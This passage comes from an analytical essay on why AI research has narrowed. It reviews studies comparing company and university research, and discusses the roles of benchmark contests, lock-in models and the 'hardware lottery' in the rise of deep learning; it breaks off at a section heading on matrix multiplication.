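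Later studies using other data mostly agree that company research is more conventional. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,250 papers with publicly available code in four areas: vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems. The database OpenAlex assigns three topics to each paper. Houssard measured the diversity of these topics by their Shannon entropy, using samples of equal size, and found that university papers were more diverse in all four areas.

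Houssard also measured how unusual each paper's combination of topics was. The method compares how often two topics appear in the same paper with how often they would if topics were shuffled among papers at random. Papers with at least one company author relied more on common pairings. Teams with both university and company authors resembled pure company teams, and Houssard concludes that a single company author is enough to shift a project towards industry's interests. But companies may prefer to collaborate with academics who already share their interests, which would produce the same result. Companies' code also used a wider mix of programming languages, so their work was not more uniform in every way.

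*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) looked at references instead of topics, and rated a paper as more novel if it cited works that other papers rarely cite together. Among conference papers from 2020, the median novelty score of university teams was 2.8 times that of company teams, and university teams were still ahead after adjusting for subfield, team size and the authors' seniority. In mixed teams, the result depended on who led the team. When academics were both first and last author, the positions that usually go to the person who did most of the work and the person who supervised it, the papers were similar in novelty to those of university teams. This is evidence against the idea that one company author is enough to make research narrower.

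Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that papers from collaborations between companies and universities did not differ significantly in content from other papers. They identified 1,919 such collaborations among 20,549 papers from two large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and academics led most of them. This is some evidence against stronger claims that companies narrow research, though a set of papers can cover fewer topics even if each paper in it looks ordinary.

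### Companies' share of the field

Estimates of how much AI research companies do range from a small minority to nearly all of it, depending on what is counted. Klinger and colleagues found that companies accounted for about 10% of appearances by organisations on AI papers, ten times their share in other subjects on arXiv. Poleg reports in *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* that company researchers still appeared on only a small minority of AI articles indexed for 2025. The share is far higher at academic conferences, where the field's most prestigious work appears. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) put it at over 45% in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*.

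These shares matter because a small group cannot narrow a field much just by working on few topics itself. Suppose universities spread their papers evenly over ten topics, while companies spread theirs evenly over only two of them. The Herfindahl index, which is higher when diversity is lower, is 0.10 for the universities and 0.50 for the companies. If companies write 20% of the papers, the index for the whole field is only 0.116. If they write 45%, it is 0.18. Companies could therefore noticeably narrow the research at conferences through their own papers, but to do the same on arXiv they would have had to change what other people work on. Klinger and colleagues also note that companies' share of papers had not risen substantially in the years when diversity stopped growing.

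Companies produce a much larger share of the most prominent AI systems than of papers. Liang and colleagues found that around 2012 universities still produced most of the models that set new records on standard tasks. In 2022, companies produced 25 such models and universities produced two. By 2023, the ten largest models all came from companies, according to figures from Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson that Houssard cites.

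Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities one, and collaborations between the two five. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. The research organisation Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations, so the list covers prominent systems and not research in general. Still, anybody who wants to study the strongest systems now has to study something a company built, often without access to the training code, which developers withheld for 80 of the 95 models.

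Money explains much of this. MIT Sloan, the business school, reports that US government agencies outside the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had spent as much on its subsidiary DeepMind in 2019. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers behind the 2023 figures, told MIT Sloan that AI research is also harder to divide between universities and companies than medical research, where companies can pay for the expensive clinical trials. A researcher who wants to add a new function to a large language model has to build on the whole model, and companies own the models.

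### Citations and collaboration

Companies could still influence the rest of the field if other researchers follow their lead. Klinger and colleagues used citations as a rough measure of this influence. Papers involving a company had 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for the rest, but the median was only one citation for company papers and zero for the others.

Company papers might get more citations because they are on popular topics, so Klinger and colleagues also modelled citation counts with a Poisson regression. With adjustments for the year and the size of the collaboration, company papers had about 2.5 times as many citations as comparable papers (the coefficient was 0.898, and e^0.898 is about 2.5). When the model also adjusted for topic, the ratio fell to between 2.1 and 2.3, so popular topics explain only a little of the advantage.

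Some of the advantage may come from collaboration. About 60% of the company papers also had a university author, and companies tended to work with universities whose papers attract many citations anyway. In Houssard's sample, mixed teams had the most citations, and pure university papers had more than pure company papers. Liang and colleagues also found that mixed teams were cited most, but in their data company teams came ahead of university teams.

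Universities also still produce much of the most influential work. *Comparing Corporate and University Publication Activity in AI/ML*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that papers with only university authors have made up a stable majority of the 100 most-cited machine learning papers since 2010. Company papers can still have more citations on average, because universities publish so many more papers.

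Citations are a poor measure of how much companies steer research. A researcher might cite a Google paper because it set the agenda, because it contains a useful tool, or because it is the result to beat. Company researchers also often cite each other. Liang and colleagues describe an "industry bubble", and Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues found in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) that papers funded by the largest technology companies were more insular than others and more likely to cite recent work.

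### Researchers who move to industry

In 2013 Google bought a start-up from Geoffrey Hinton's university laboratory and hired him and two of his students. Many other researchers have since moved from universities to companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to confidential US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, but industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, so the published record increasingly understates what company researchers do.

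Companies can attract AI researchers with higher pay. In 2021 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million in 2015 dollars, compared with about $390,000 for the top 1% in universities. After 2017, researchers under 40 left universities more often for firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Their moves to other firms, including start-ups that might be expected to try stranger ideas, stayed flat. Google may account for some of the rise because it turned 20 in 2018 and so began to count as an older firm. The earnings and employment records end in 2021.

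Companies have tended to recruit researchers who were already successful. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) followed 60,701 researchers, about 8% of whom moved from universities to industry. Those who moved had more papers and citations than those who stayed and those who had always worked in industry. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) found that young, highly cited academics at leading institutions were the most likely to leave.

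Miserocchi and colleagues came closest to an experiment. They used data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Among authors who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, they compared those who were accepted with rejected authors who had similar reviews, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised an author's chance of working at one of six big technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect reached 9.4 points after three years. The accepted papers still had slightly better average reviews than the rejected ones, so some of the effect may be due to companies judging the quality of the work for themselves.

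Researchers who move to industry publish much less afterwards. Akcigit and colleagues found that, three years after the move, they were publishing 64% fewer papers and obtaining 530% more patents compared with researchers who moved between universities. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who moved to big firms with those who entered tenure-track university jobs. Five years later, those at big firms were publishing 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science. Within AI, the drop was smallest in language processing. Their published work therefore shifts towards AI, and probably towards language models.

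The evidence on quality is mixed. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that novelty and impact both tend to fall after researchers move to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people at big firms became less likely to publish any cited work, but more likely to produce an AI paper in the top tenth by citations. The second result leaves out researchers whose papers had no citations. If companies let their staff publish only the strongest results, the proportion of highly cited papers could rise even if the research was no better. The fall in novelty is also ambiguous, because companies tend to hire people after an unusually good run, and their work might have become less original wherever they were employed.

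### Steering, hiring or getting there first

The evidence on hiring is the strongest. In the years before they moved, researchers who went on to big firms published almost twice as many papers in the main AI areas as those who went on to tenure-track jobs. Much of the narrowness of company research therefore came from hiring people who already worked in those areas. But hiring explains the mix of topics at companies better than it explains the mix in the field. If a vision researcher leaves Stanford for Google and continues the same work, AI research as a whole is no narrower. The field's mix changes only if the researcher switches topic or stops publishing, or if Stanford fills the post with someone from a different area.

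Companies also developed some important ideas first. Liang and colleagues list Google's transformer and Microsoft's ResNet, an influential design for image recognition. Other researchers had good technical reasons to adopt both. If most of companies' influence comes from ideas like these, the field has concentrated on certain methods because they worked, and companies were early to find them. The citation figures cannot rule this out, because two papers on the same topic can differ greatly in quality.

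Companies may also steer researchers towards topics they would not otherwise have chosen, through grants, joint projects, access to computing power and the prospect of a job. The ICLR result suggests one route. If an accepted paper improves a student's chance of a very well-paid job, the student has a reason to choose a topic that ICLR reviewers will like. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured whether students choose topics that way. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, points out that corporate involvement may divert people into applied problems but also gives them data, engineers and practical questions they would not otherwise have had.

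Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive and cannot show causation. A better test would need a change in company involvement that is unrelated to anyone's choice of topic, which a sudden hiring freeze might provide. Researchers could compare people who finished their doctorates just before the freeze with people from the same departments, working on the same topics, who finished just after it. The groups' topics should diverge if company jobs change what people study, but stay much the same if companies only select people for what they already study.

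University researchers may take up company ideas because companies fund them, or because companies reach good ideas first. To test this, suppose a firm cancels its grants to half of a group of similar laboratories for financial reasons. All the laboratories can still read the firm's papers, so if its ideas spread because they are good, both halves should keep adopting them. If the ideas spread because of the funding, the laboratories that lost it should move back towards other subjects. A laboratory might also drop a good idea because it can no longer pay for the computers, so the comparison would have to include ideas that are cheap to try.

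The ICLR data alone are not enough for either purpose. Having a paper accepted may encourage an author to stay with a topic, regardless of their next job. Miserocchi and colleagues have compared how much movers publish in broad areas of AI, such as vision and language processing, but have not yet looked at narrower topics. They expect research on fairness and theory to decline and work on large language models to grow. Any such study would also miss research that the companies keep secret.

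### Public computing and minority approaches

The remedy depends on the cause. If universities lose people mainly because of salaries, buying more computers will not bring them back. If companies are merely first to good ideas, restricting their collaborations with universities could slow the spread of those ideas without making research more varied. Klinger and colleagues list several policy options but say there is too little evidence on mechanisms to recommend specific ones with confidence.

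One way to broaden participation is to provide public computing power, so that academics can work on large models without a company's help. Akcigit and colleagues think public computing and access to data may matter as much as traditional research subsidies. Public computing would also help outsiders check companies' claims. It might do little for the diversity of methods, and could even reduce it, because researchers given time on a cluster of graphics chips will mostly use it for deep learning, the method those chips suit. A programme meant to broaden research would have to reserve some of its money for people who need something else, such as different hardware or several years of salaries.

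Klinger and colleagues therefore also suggest long-term funding for "runner-up" techniques that perform worse today but might contribute to later breakthroughs. Governments could pay for AI in areas with little data or high stakes, where the standard methods may not be good enough, and for new benchmarks that show the strengths of other designs. The essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that teams, not individual stars, do the most important scientific work. If that is right, a university might preserve more by keeping a whole group together than by trying to match an enormous salary offer to one researcher.

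Klinger and colleagues name three obstacles to all of this. First, officials have an incentive to back whatever looks strongest now, because it is more likely to help the economy soon, and talk of a global AI race adds to the pressure. Second, they lack information. A researcher with an unfashionable idea knows more about its prospects than the people giving out grants, and has reason to exaggerate them. If few others work on the idea, there may be nobody independent to ask. Third, spreading small grants over many approaches would limit the money lost on a bad choice, but it could leave each approach with too little money to make progress.

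The last obstacle is that public research budgets are much smaller than those of the technology companies, so Klinger and colleagues doubt that targeted grants could change the field's direction on their own. They suggest adding regulations that make companies pay for algorithmic failures, environmental damage and heavy use of personal data, which would give the companies reasons to look for alternatives. Budget size is less of a problem if a government has a more modest aim, such as keeping a few dozen people working on a neglected method. That costs very little compared with training a leading model, unless demonstrating what the method can do takes enormous computing power.

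## How did benchmarks and early success favour one approach?

Someone has to judge whether a neglected method is promising before anyone funds it. Since the late 1980s, AI researchers have made such judgements largely with benchmarks, which combine a task, a shared dataset and a score, usually accuracy. Koch and Peterson trace the field's monoculture to this practice. They argue that benchmarks rewarded accuracy above everything else, and that deep learning was the method that could keep improving in accuracy with more data and computing power.

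### AI before shared scores

Symbolic AI researchers had no common measure of progress. They usually demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, such as puzzles or a simulated robot that moved blocks, and expected the solutions to work on realistic ones. They rarely did, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps. A program with ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to search after five steps and ten billion after ten.

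Research funders could not measure progress. DARPA preferred to fund people rather than projects, and in the 1980s its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they instead watched how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grant holders in the room reacted.

Character recognition did have a shared test. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and Highleyman offered to post copies to anyone working on the problem. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy recognised only 19.6% of these characters when the pair tested it. One of those inventors, Bledsoe, later trained the method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it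 on those from the other ten. This was probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data, which is now standard practice. Koch and Peterson's picture of a field without standards therefore fits the well-funded symbolic laboratories better than it fits early AI as a whole.

### DARPA's speech contests

Funding for speech recognition had been scarce since 1969, when John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared it to schemes for turning water into petrol. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Each team would build a program to transcribe new recordings, and the team whose program got the most words right would win the grant. All the teams would have to share their methods.

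Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. A team from Carnegie Mellon entered a speech recognition system built on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as a series of unseen states, such as the sounds a speaker intends, each of which produces various audio signals with different probabilities. The program learns these probabilities from recordings and uses them to find the most likely words. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one by a wide margin.

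Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The word score was crude, since it ignored grammar and meaning and counted a mistake in a trivial word as heavily as one in a crucial word. Still, two contests settled which system transcribed speech better, after years of argument had failed to. Linguists who wanted to know how people understand language learned little from the result.

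The contests also let DARPA set the research agenda. It chose the problems, divided them into measurable tasks and invited companies to compete with universities. Researchers had less freedom than before, but most accepted this because money was short.

### One score, many methods

Researchers in language processing, information retrieval and computer vision adopted the speech field's practice of ranking systems by accuracy. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs released MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that became one of the best-known datasets in machine learning. Conferences began to hold their own contests, and companies paid for some of them. Eventually, researchers almost needed a record score to publish at the leading conferences, although it did not guarantee acceptance.

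For about 25 years, this did not produce a monoculture. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, whose reasoning people can follow, were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s. Support vector machines, which separate categories by drawing the widest possible boundary between them, took over in the mid-1990s, and new kinds of Bayesian model rivalled them in the 2000s. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, the field's turn to probability did not at first depend on neural networks.

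Koch and Peterson give two reasons for this variety. First, data and computing power were limited, so several families of methods reached similar accuracy. Second, reviewers and theorists cared about qualities other than accuracy. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could get credit for learning from little data. One influential theory required learning algorithms to be computationally efficient, and another linked good predictions to simple models.

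Researchers ranked methods by accuracy from 1987, but the methods stayed diverse until 2012, so benchmarks alone cannot have caused the monoculture. It also required a method that could far outperform the others on accuracy, the one quality the benchmarks measured.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

This happened on a benchmark called ImageNet. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li took the noun categories of WordNet, a large database of English words, and set out to collect about a thousand labelled pictures for each. By 2010, according to Princeton Engineering, Li, her graduate students and a crowd of online workers had compiled millions of images. Understanding AI reports that a mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far". The annual ImageNet contest used a smaller version with 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million pictures.

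AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest mostly because of its size, and its makers could train a network that large because they used graphics chips. The benchmark made the result hard to dismiss. All entrants were scored the same way on the same images, and a lead of ten percentage points was too large to attribute to luck or careful tuning.

The statistician David Donoho thinks deep learning did not have to win in 2012. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he points to later work in which a more mathematically coherent, easier to explain and less computationally demanding design matched AlexNet's gain. He suggests that if somebody had entered it then, it might have attracted the investment and led to generations of improved designs. His doubt is reasonable, but matching AlexNet's score is much easier than matching what deep learning achieved in the following decade, and nobody has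 shown that the alternative would have kept improving.

### Counting papers by method

Koch and Peterson found that deep learning surged from 2013, while older methods held steady in number and lost share. They searched the titles, abstracts and topic labels of about 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues, for keywords from five approaches. They then used a statistical model to estimate how fast new papers on each approach were appearing, with margins of uncertainty, and to identify when the rate had clearly changed.

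Koch and Peterson describe the older methods as having "effectively faded away". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, repeats the claim but describes them as rapidly fading away. The flat curves do not support that wording.

The counts have other limits. A keyword search misses papers that use a method without naming it, and searching only 14 venues leaves out work sent to statistics journals or specialist meetings. The series also stops in 2018, before the largest language models. Most importantly, the surge after 2013 could have happened either because benchmarks distorted the field or because researchers recognised a better method.

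Koch and Peterson base their account of the causes mainly on archives and 45 long interviews. They spoke to the DARPA managers who introduced the contests, inventors of statistical methods, researchers at large companies and critics of deep learning. Many leaders of the symbolic era had died, so they interviewed people who had trained in those leaders' groups. Such interviews are good evidence of what researchers believed would help their careers, but they cannot establish what those researchers would have done under another system of evaluation. That would require a comparison, for instance with a similar field that had the same chips and data but did not rank papers by accuracy, and no such field exists.

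### Why the leading method keeps its lead

Koch and Peterson argue that if only the top score earns a good publication, the safest project is to make a small change to the current best method. Suppose a method scored 80 when it was new and now scores 90, after thousands of people improved its settings, software and training procedure over ten years. A student invents a rival that scores 85 at the first attempt. That beats the leading method's first score, but it is five points behind on the leaderboard. The student could spend several years trying to close the gap, without knowing whether that is possible, or could adjust the leading method, reach 90.3 and publish this year.

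The choice of test can add to the advantage, because successful teams help to determine which tests later teams use. Orr and Kang describe how datasets often become benchmarks informally. A team picks a dataset because it is convenient, the paper does well, and later teams have to use the same dataset so that readers can compare results.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning. Large networks did unusually well on accuracy, but they were hard to understand, which made it harder for reviewers to judge them in any other way. Reviewers can check a proof if a method has one, but with an opaque network they may have little except the score. Anything the score doesn't measure then tends to be overlooked, and critics have recently argued that this is a particular problem for questions about safety.

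Benchmarks can also displace a leading approach quickly, because they rank entries by score regardless of reputation. Neural networks had been out of fashion for years when AlexNet won. Benchmarks discourage work on promising new ideas that score slightly below the leader, but they draw attention to new ideas that score far above it. How much they hold back research depends on which kind of idea is more common, and nobody has counted the ideas that researchers abandoned because of a slightly lower score.

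### Increasing returns and lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied a more general version of this problem in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He considered technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful as more people adopt them, because users gain experience and engineers build improved versions. Research methods share this property to some extent, since each new user may add software, training courses or a trick that helps the next user.

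Suppose researchers choose one at a time between two methods. Choosing method A gives a benefit of 10, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of A. Choosing method B gives 8, plus 3 for each earlier adopter of B.

| Earlier adopters of the same method | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 38 |
| 100 | 110 | 308 |

The first researcher can get 10 from A or 8 from B, and chooses A. The second can get 11 from A but still only 8 from B, which nobody has tried, and also chooses A. Every later researcher does the same, so B is never adopted, although it would yield more once two people had adopted it. Each researcher takes the better option available at the time, but ten of them receive a total of 145 from A when they would have received 215 from B.

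Each researcher who adopts A makes it more expensive to move the field to B. At the start, a grant of slightly more than 2 would persuade the first researcher to try B. B would then be worth 11 to the second researcher and A only 10, so everyone would follow without further help. After 100 people have chosen A, the next one would need more than 102 to choose B. A funder would have to pay 34 consecutive researchers, at a total cost of about 1,785, before B could compete unaided. A smaller programme would leave A in place.

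In the example, A wins because it starts ahead. Arthur also showed how chance can decide the winner. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 8 to half the researchers, and the values are reversed for the other half. Each method's value now rises by 1 with each adopter, and the two kinds of researcher arrive in random order. At first, everyone chooses the method they naturally prefer. But if B happens to get three adopters ahead, even people who naturally prefer A will do better with B, so everyone chooses B from then on. Sooner or later one method will get that far ahead, and knowing everyone's preferences does not help to predict which. If each method instead became less valuable as more people adopted it, the chance differences would average out and researchers would split between the two methods.

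Arthur's results assume that adopters cannot wait and that their payoff is fixed when they choose, so an early adopter gains nothing if others follow. They also assume that no company owns either technology and can promote it at a loss in the hope of later profit, and that returns keep rising. If both methods stop improving after a while, they can coexist.

Research meets these conditions only in part. A pioneer of method B would earn citations and perhaps prizes if others followed, which gives ambitious people a reason to go first, and a wealthy funder can support B for years. But Arthur found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the published version of the argument, that expectations can make lock-in worse. A doctoral student who thinks most future jobs will involve deep learning has a reason to choose it whatever its present merits.

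The example assumes that B improves three times as fast as A for each adopter. This is the hardest assumption to check, because nobody knows the rate for a real research method until many people have tried it. Before 2012, deep learning resembled method B. It had few adopters and modest results, but improved greatly once people invested in it. It overtook its rivals partly because a small group had kept working on it against their short-term interests, so the field was not locked in then. Switching to another method may be harder now that most researchers use the same one, whereas in 2012 they were divided among several.

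### Alternatives that pay off later

Even without increasing returns, researchers may neglect alternatives. Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, modelled an economy in which inventors choose between improving a technology in use today and working on one that people will need later. He found that the market can produce too little diversity. Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, illustrates this with electric cars. While few people bought them, a better design would earn little at first. By the time a mass market arrived, other inventors would probably have improved on the design and taken the profit.

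Suppose an invention will be worth 100 in ten years, but each year until then there is a 20% chance that a rival's improvement will replace it. It has about an 11% chance of surviving (0.8^10), so the inventor can expect to earn about 11 and will not do the work if it costs 30. Yet society might gain nearly the full 100, because the rivals' improvements would build on the original idea.

Acemoglu assumes that inventors work for profit, that they receive nothing from those who later build on their work, and that the alternative will be useful one day. The first two assumptions fit companies better than universities, where researchers can still get credit for ideas that others have improved. But universities often decide on a permanent post within a few years, so that credit may come too late to help a researcher get one. The last assumption is a bigger obstacle to applying the model to AI.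 The world was going to need alternatives to oil at some point, but nobody knows whether it will need an alternative to deep learning, or which one.

### The case for benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks point to the speed of progress. Donoho attributes it to three habits that machine learning researchers adopted more fully than other scientists: sharing data, sharing code, and competing on tasks with a public score. A researcher who reads about a new result can often rerun the experiment within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves, so useful ideas spread quickly through the field.

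Donoho argues that a field needs all three habits. Researchers who share data and code but have no common task explore in different directions, with no agreed way to tell which work is an advance. If a contest doesn't require shared code, other researchers can't build on the winning method. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to improve film recommendations, had this weakness, as did some DARPA contests that let teams keep their methods secret. Companies that announce record scores without publishing their methods have revived the problem. Donoho's evidence is mostly his own observation of several fields over decades, and he does not separate the effect of these habits from that of money and faster computers. But his explanation fits the history of speech recognition well.

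Donoho's defence of benchmarks also favours no particular method. He believes that other approaches would have improved too with the same investment and habits. One can therefore accept his defence and still doubt that deep learning was the only method that could have succeeded.

Critics of deep learning have sometimes asked for more theory. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared the training of deep networks to alchemy when they accepted an award at the NeurIPS conference in 2017. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that keeping to methods because they have a theory, when others work better, is like looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is good there. Koch and Peterson think this reply shows a strength of the monoculture, which is that researchers who agree on one measure of success can move on without waiting for theorists or reviewers.

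A more technical worry is that researchers have tuned their models to the quirks of a few datasets, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on other data. Moritz Hardt, in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accepts most of the standard criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that benchmarks worked because models' rankings carry over to new data even when their scores do not.

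*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested image classifiers on new sets of images collected to resemble the originals. Accuracy dropped, by 11% to 14% on one set, but the models' ranking hardly changed. In one comparison, none of the 13 best models moved more than one place.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, went further and built a dataset to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. It matches ImageNet's size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures each, but shares none of its categories. The new categories are deliberately arbitrary, whereas ImageNet's include 147 kinds of dog. A program assigned the labels by comparing web captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked them. They then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch, with the same amount of tuning for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet,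 but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets.

This is strong evidence that progress on ImageNet was real and did not depend on the particular pictures chosen. It is weaker evidence about the monoculture, because all nine designs are deep networks. The comparison included no support vector machine or Bayesian model, which might have ranked differently. The new dataset also kept ImageNet's large size, the feature that helped deep learning most. Salaudeen and Hardt note that an earlier study found rankings agreed less closely on smaller and older datasets, though accuracy on those datasets still correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet. The new dataset also changed only the pictures, not the criterion for success. A benchmark that rewarded learning from 50 examples, or explaining each answer, could have produced a different ranking.

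Hardt warns that rankings are less reliable for language models. Developers train them on much of the internet, so one model may have seen material similar to the test and another may not. He suggests giving every model the same practice material before the test. Many benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, so adding weaker models can change which model leads, just as adding candidates can change who wins an election. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tasks out of three, so that X has an average rank of 1.33 and Y has 1.67. Now add two weaker models that come last on the first two tasks but beat X on the third, where Y is still first. X's average rank worsens to 2 while Y's stays at 1.67, so Y takes the lead. A researcher who builds on the top model may therefore be choosing it because of which other models were entered.

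### Progress without free exploration

Koch and Peterson concede that the monoculture's success challenges the post-war belief that progress depends on basic research, in which scientists follow their curiosity and applications come later. In the symbolic era, AI researchers had that freedom and generous funding, but their field stalled. It advanced fastest after outsiders began to set its tasks and reduced success to a number. In their account, the long-standing goal of general AI came closer because researchers concentrated on commercial tasks, such as automated customer service, and not because they had a theory of the mind. They call the question of whether monocultures are better or worse than basic science at producing knowledge "unanswerable".

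Benchmark contests were very good at finding out which existing ideas worked and at driving people to improve them, but many of those ideas came from people who were not trying to raise a benchmark score. The hidden Markov model was about twenty years old when it won DARPA's contest. AlexNet closely resembled a network from 1989, and the training technique backpropagation became popular in the 1980s through researchers who were interested in the brain and the mind. Benchmarks may therefore have used up a stock of ideas that freer research had built up. If so, the field still needs such research, though perhaps much less of it than the traditional view implies.

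Predicting protein shapes shows the strength and limits of benchmarks. Biologists had held a regular contest on the problem since 1994, with shared data and a clear score, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved the task. But Koch and Peterson point out that biologists understand little more than before about how a protein folds, because the contest scored only the final shape.

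## Do ideas win because they fit the available chips?

A method's score on a benchmark depends partly on the computer that runs it. AlexNet, for example, relied on graphics chips developed for video games. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that such luck has often decided which research ideas succeed. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

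The weak form of the argument is that chips and software make some ideas much more expensive to try than others. The strong form is that better ideas have lost because of that expense. Researchers can measure the expense, but to test the strong form they would also have to know how a losing idea would have done on other machines.

### Babbage, neural networks and LISP

Hooker's earliest case is the analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s. Nobody built it, which Hooker attributes partly to Babbage's trouble getting parts made precisely enough. A century later, the pioneers of electronic computers had to rediscover several of his ideas.

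Later evidence has weakened this case. Between 1985 and 2002, the Science Museum in London built Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler machine for calculating mathematical tables. The builders kept to the precision that Babbage could have achieved, and the finished machine, which has 8,000 parts, works. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, this shows that a lack of precision did not defeat him. The same museum's *A Brief History* lists many other causes, including runaway costs, unstable politics and Babbage's prickly character. His first engine had cost the British Treasury £17,500, the price of 22 new steam locomotives, and work on it stopped in 1833 after a quarrel with his toolmaker.

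The analytical engine was much larger than the machine in London, so the London machine's success doesn't prove that Victorian workshops could have made the analytical engine. But Knowledge at Wharton's *An irascible genius and his difference engine* reports that Doron Swade, the curator who led the London project, rejects the conventional view that they could have made neither. If Swade is right, a lack of money and allies held Babbage back more than the technology of his time did.

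Neural networks are a much better example. Researchers invented backpropagation in the 1960s, reinvented it twice, and in 1989 used it to train convolutional networks, the same type as AlexNet. Yet most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until after 2010. Hooker mainly blames the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer. A CPU can carry out almost any sequence of instructions, but its data must pass through a single channel to and from memory. Training a deep network takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, and the data for them quickly overloads that channel.

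Some engineers did build other machines, but by Hooker's account, most of those in the 1980s suited logic programming better than neural networks. Too few customers, she says, bought the neural-network chips of the 1990s to pay for improved versions. People were already buying graphics chips, known as GPUs, to play video games. GPUs do the same simple calculation on many pixels at once, and in the 2000s researchers discovered that they could use this ability to train neural networks.

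This history is close to an experiment, because the same idea failed on one generation of machines and succeeded on another, but other conditions also changed. ImageNet gave researchers far more labelled pictures than they had before, and ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Deep learning might have succeeded without graphics chips, but later and at greater expense.

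Hooker illustrates the difference in expense with a network that learned to recognise cats. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes how Google researchers trained the network on unlabelled images for three days, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. A year later, Hooker writes, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

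Those figures understate the equipment used. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) used three servers, each with four graphics chips and two four-core processors, for a total of 12 graphics chips and 24 processor cores. This was still a very large saving. The network's best cat detector, a single unit, told cats from other pictures with 73% accuracy, when guessing would have scored 65%.

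Coates and colleagues also changed the network to suit the chips. Originally, each unit took input from its own small patch of the image, and their first code ran at about 300 billion operations a second on chips capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the units into blocks that shared a patch, so that the chip could process each block as one compact multiplication. This raised the speed of the main calculations to between 700 and 885 billion operations a second. Researchers who adapt an idea this way keep it in use, but they may also drop the parts of it that do not suit the chip.

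The first experiment shows that ordinary processors could train such a network if somebody paid for 1,000 machines. Graphics chips made the idea affordable to university laboratories, which supports the weak claim. But they did not guarantee good results. When Coates and colleagues trained a network six times larger, its best cat detector was less accurate, at 69%.

Software can favour an idea too. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly wrote programs in LISP or Prolog, which are well suited to logic and rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, so people who worked on them usually made do with low-level languages such as C++. Software designed for neural networks became common only in the 2000s. Hooker argues that one cannot separate the long popularity of symbolic AI from the tools that made it convenient.

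The tools may have been more a result of that popularity than a cause. John McCarthy created LISP for AI research in the late 1950s, when many of the field's founders already favoured symbols and logic. By Hooker's dates, the two languages remained dominant for about ten years after symbolic AI lost its lead, so convenient software was not enough to keep it there.

### Why matrix multiplication is so fast

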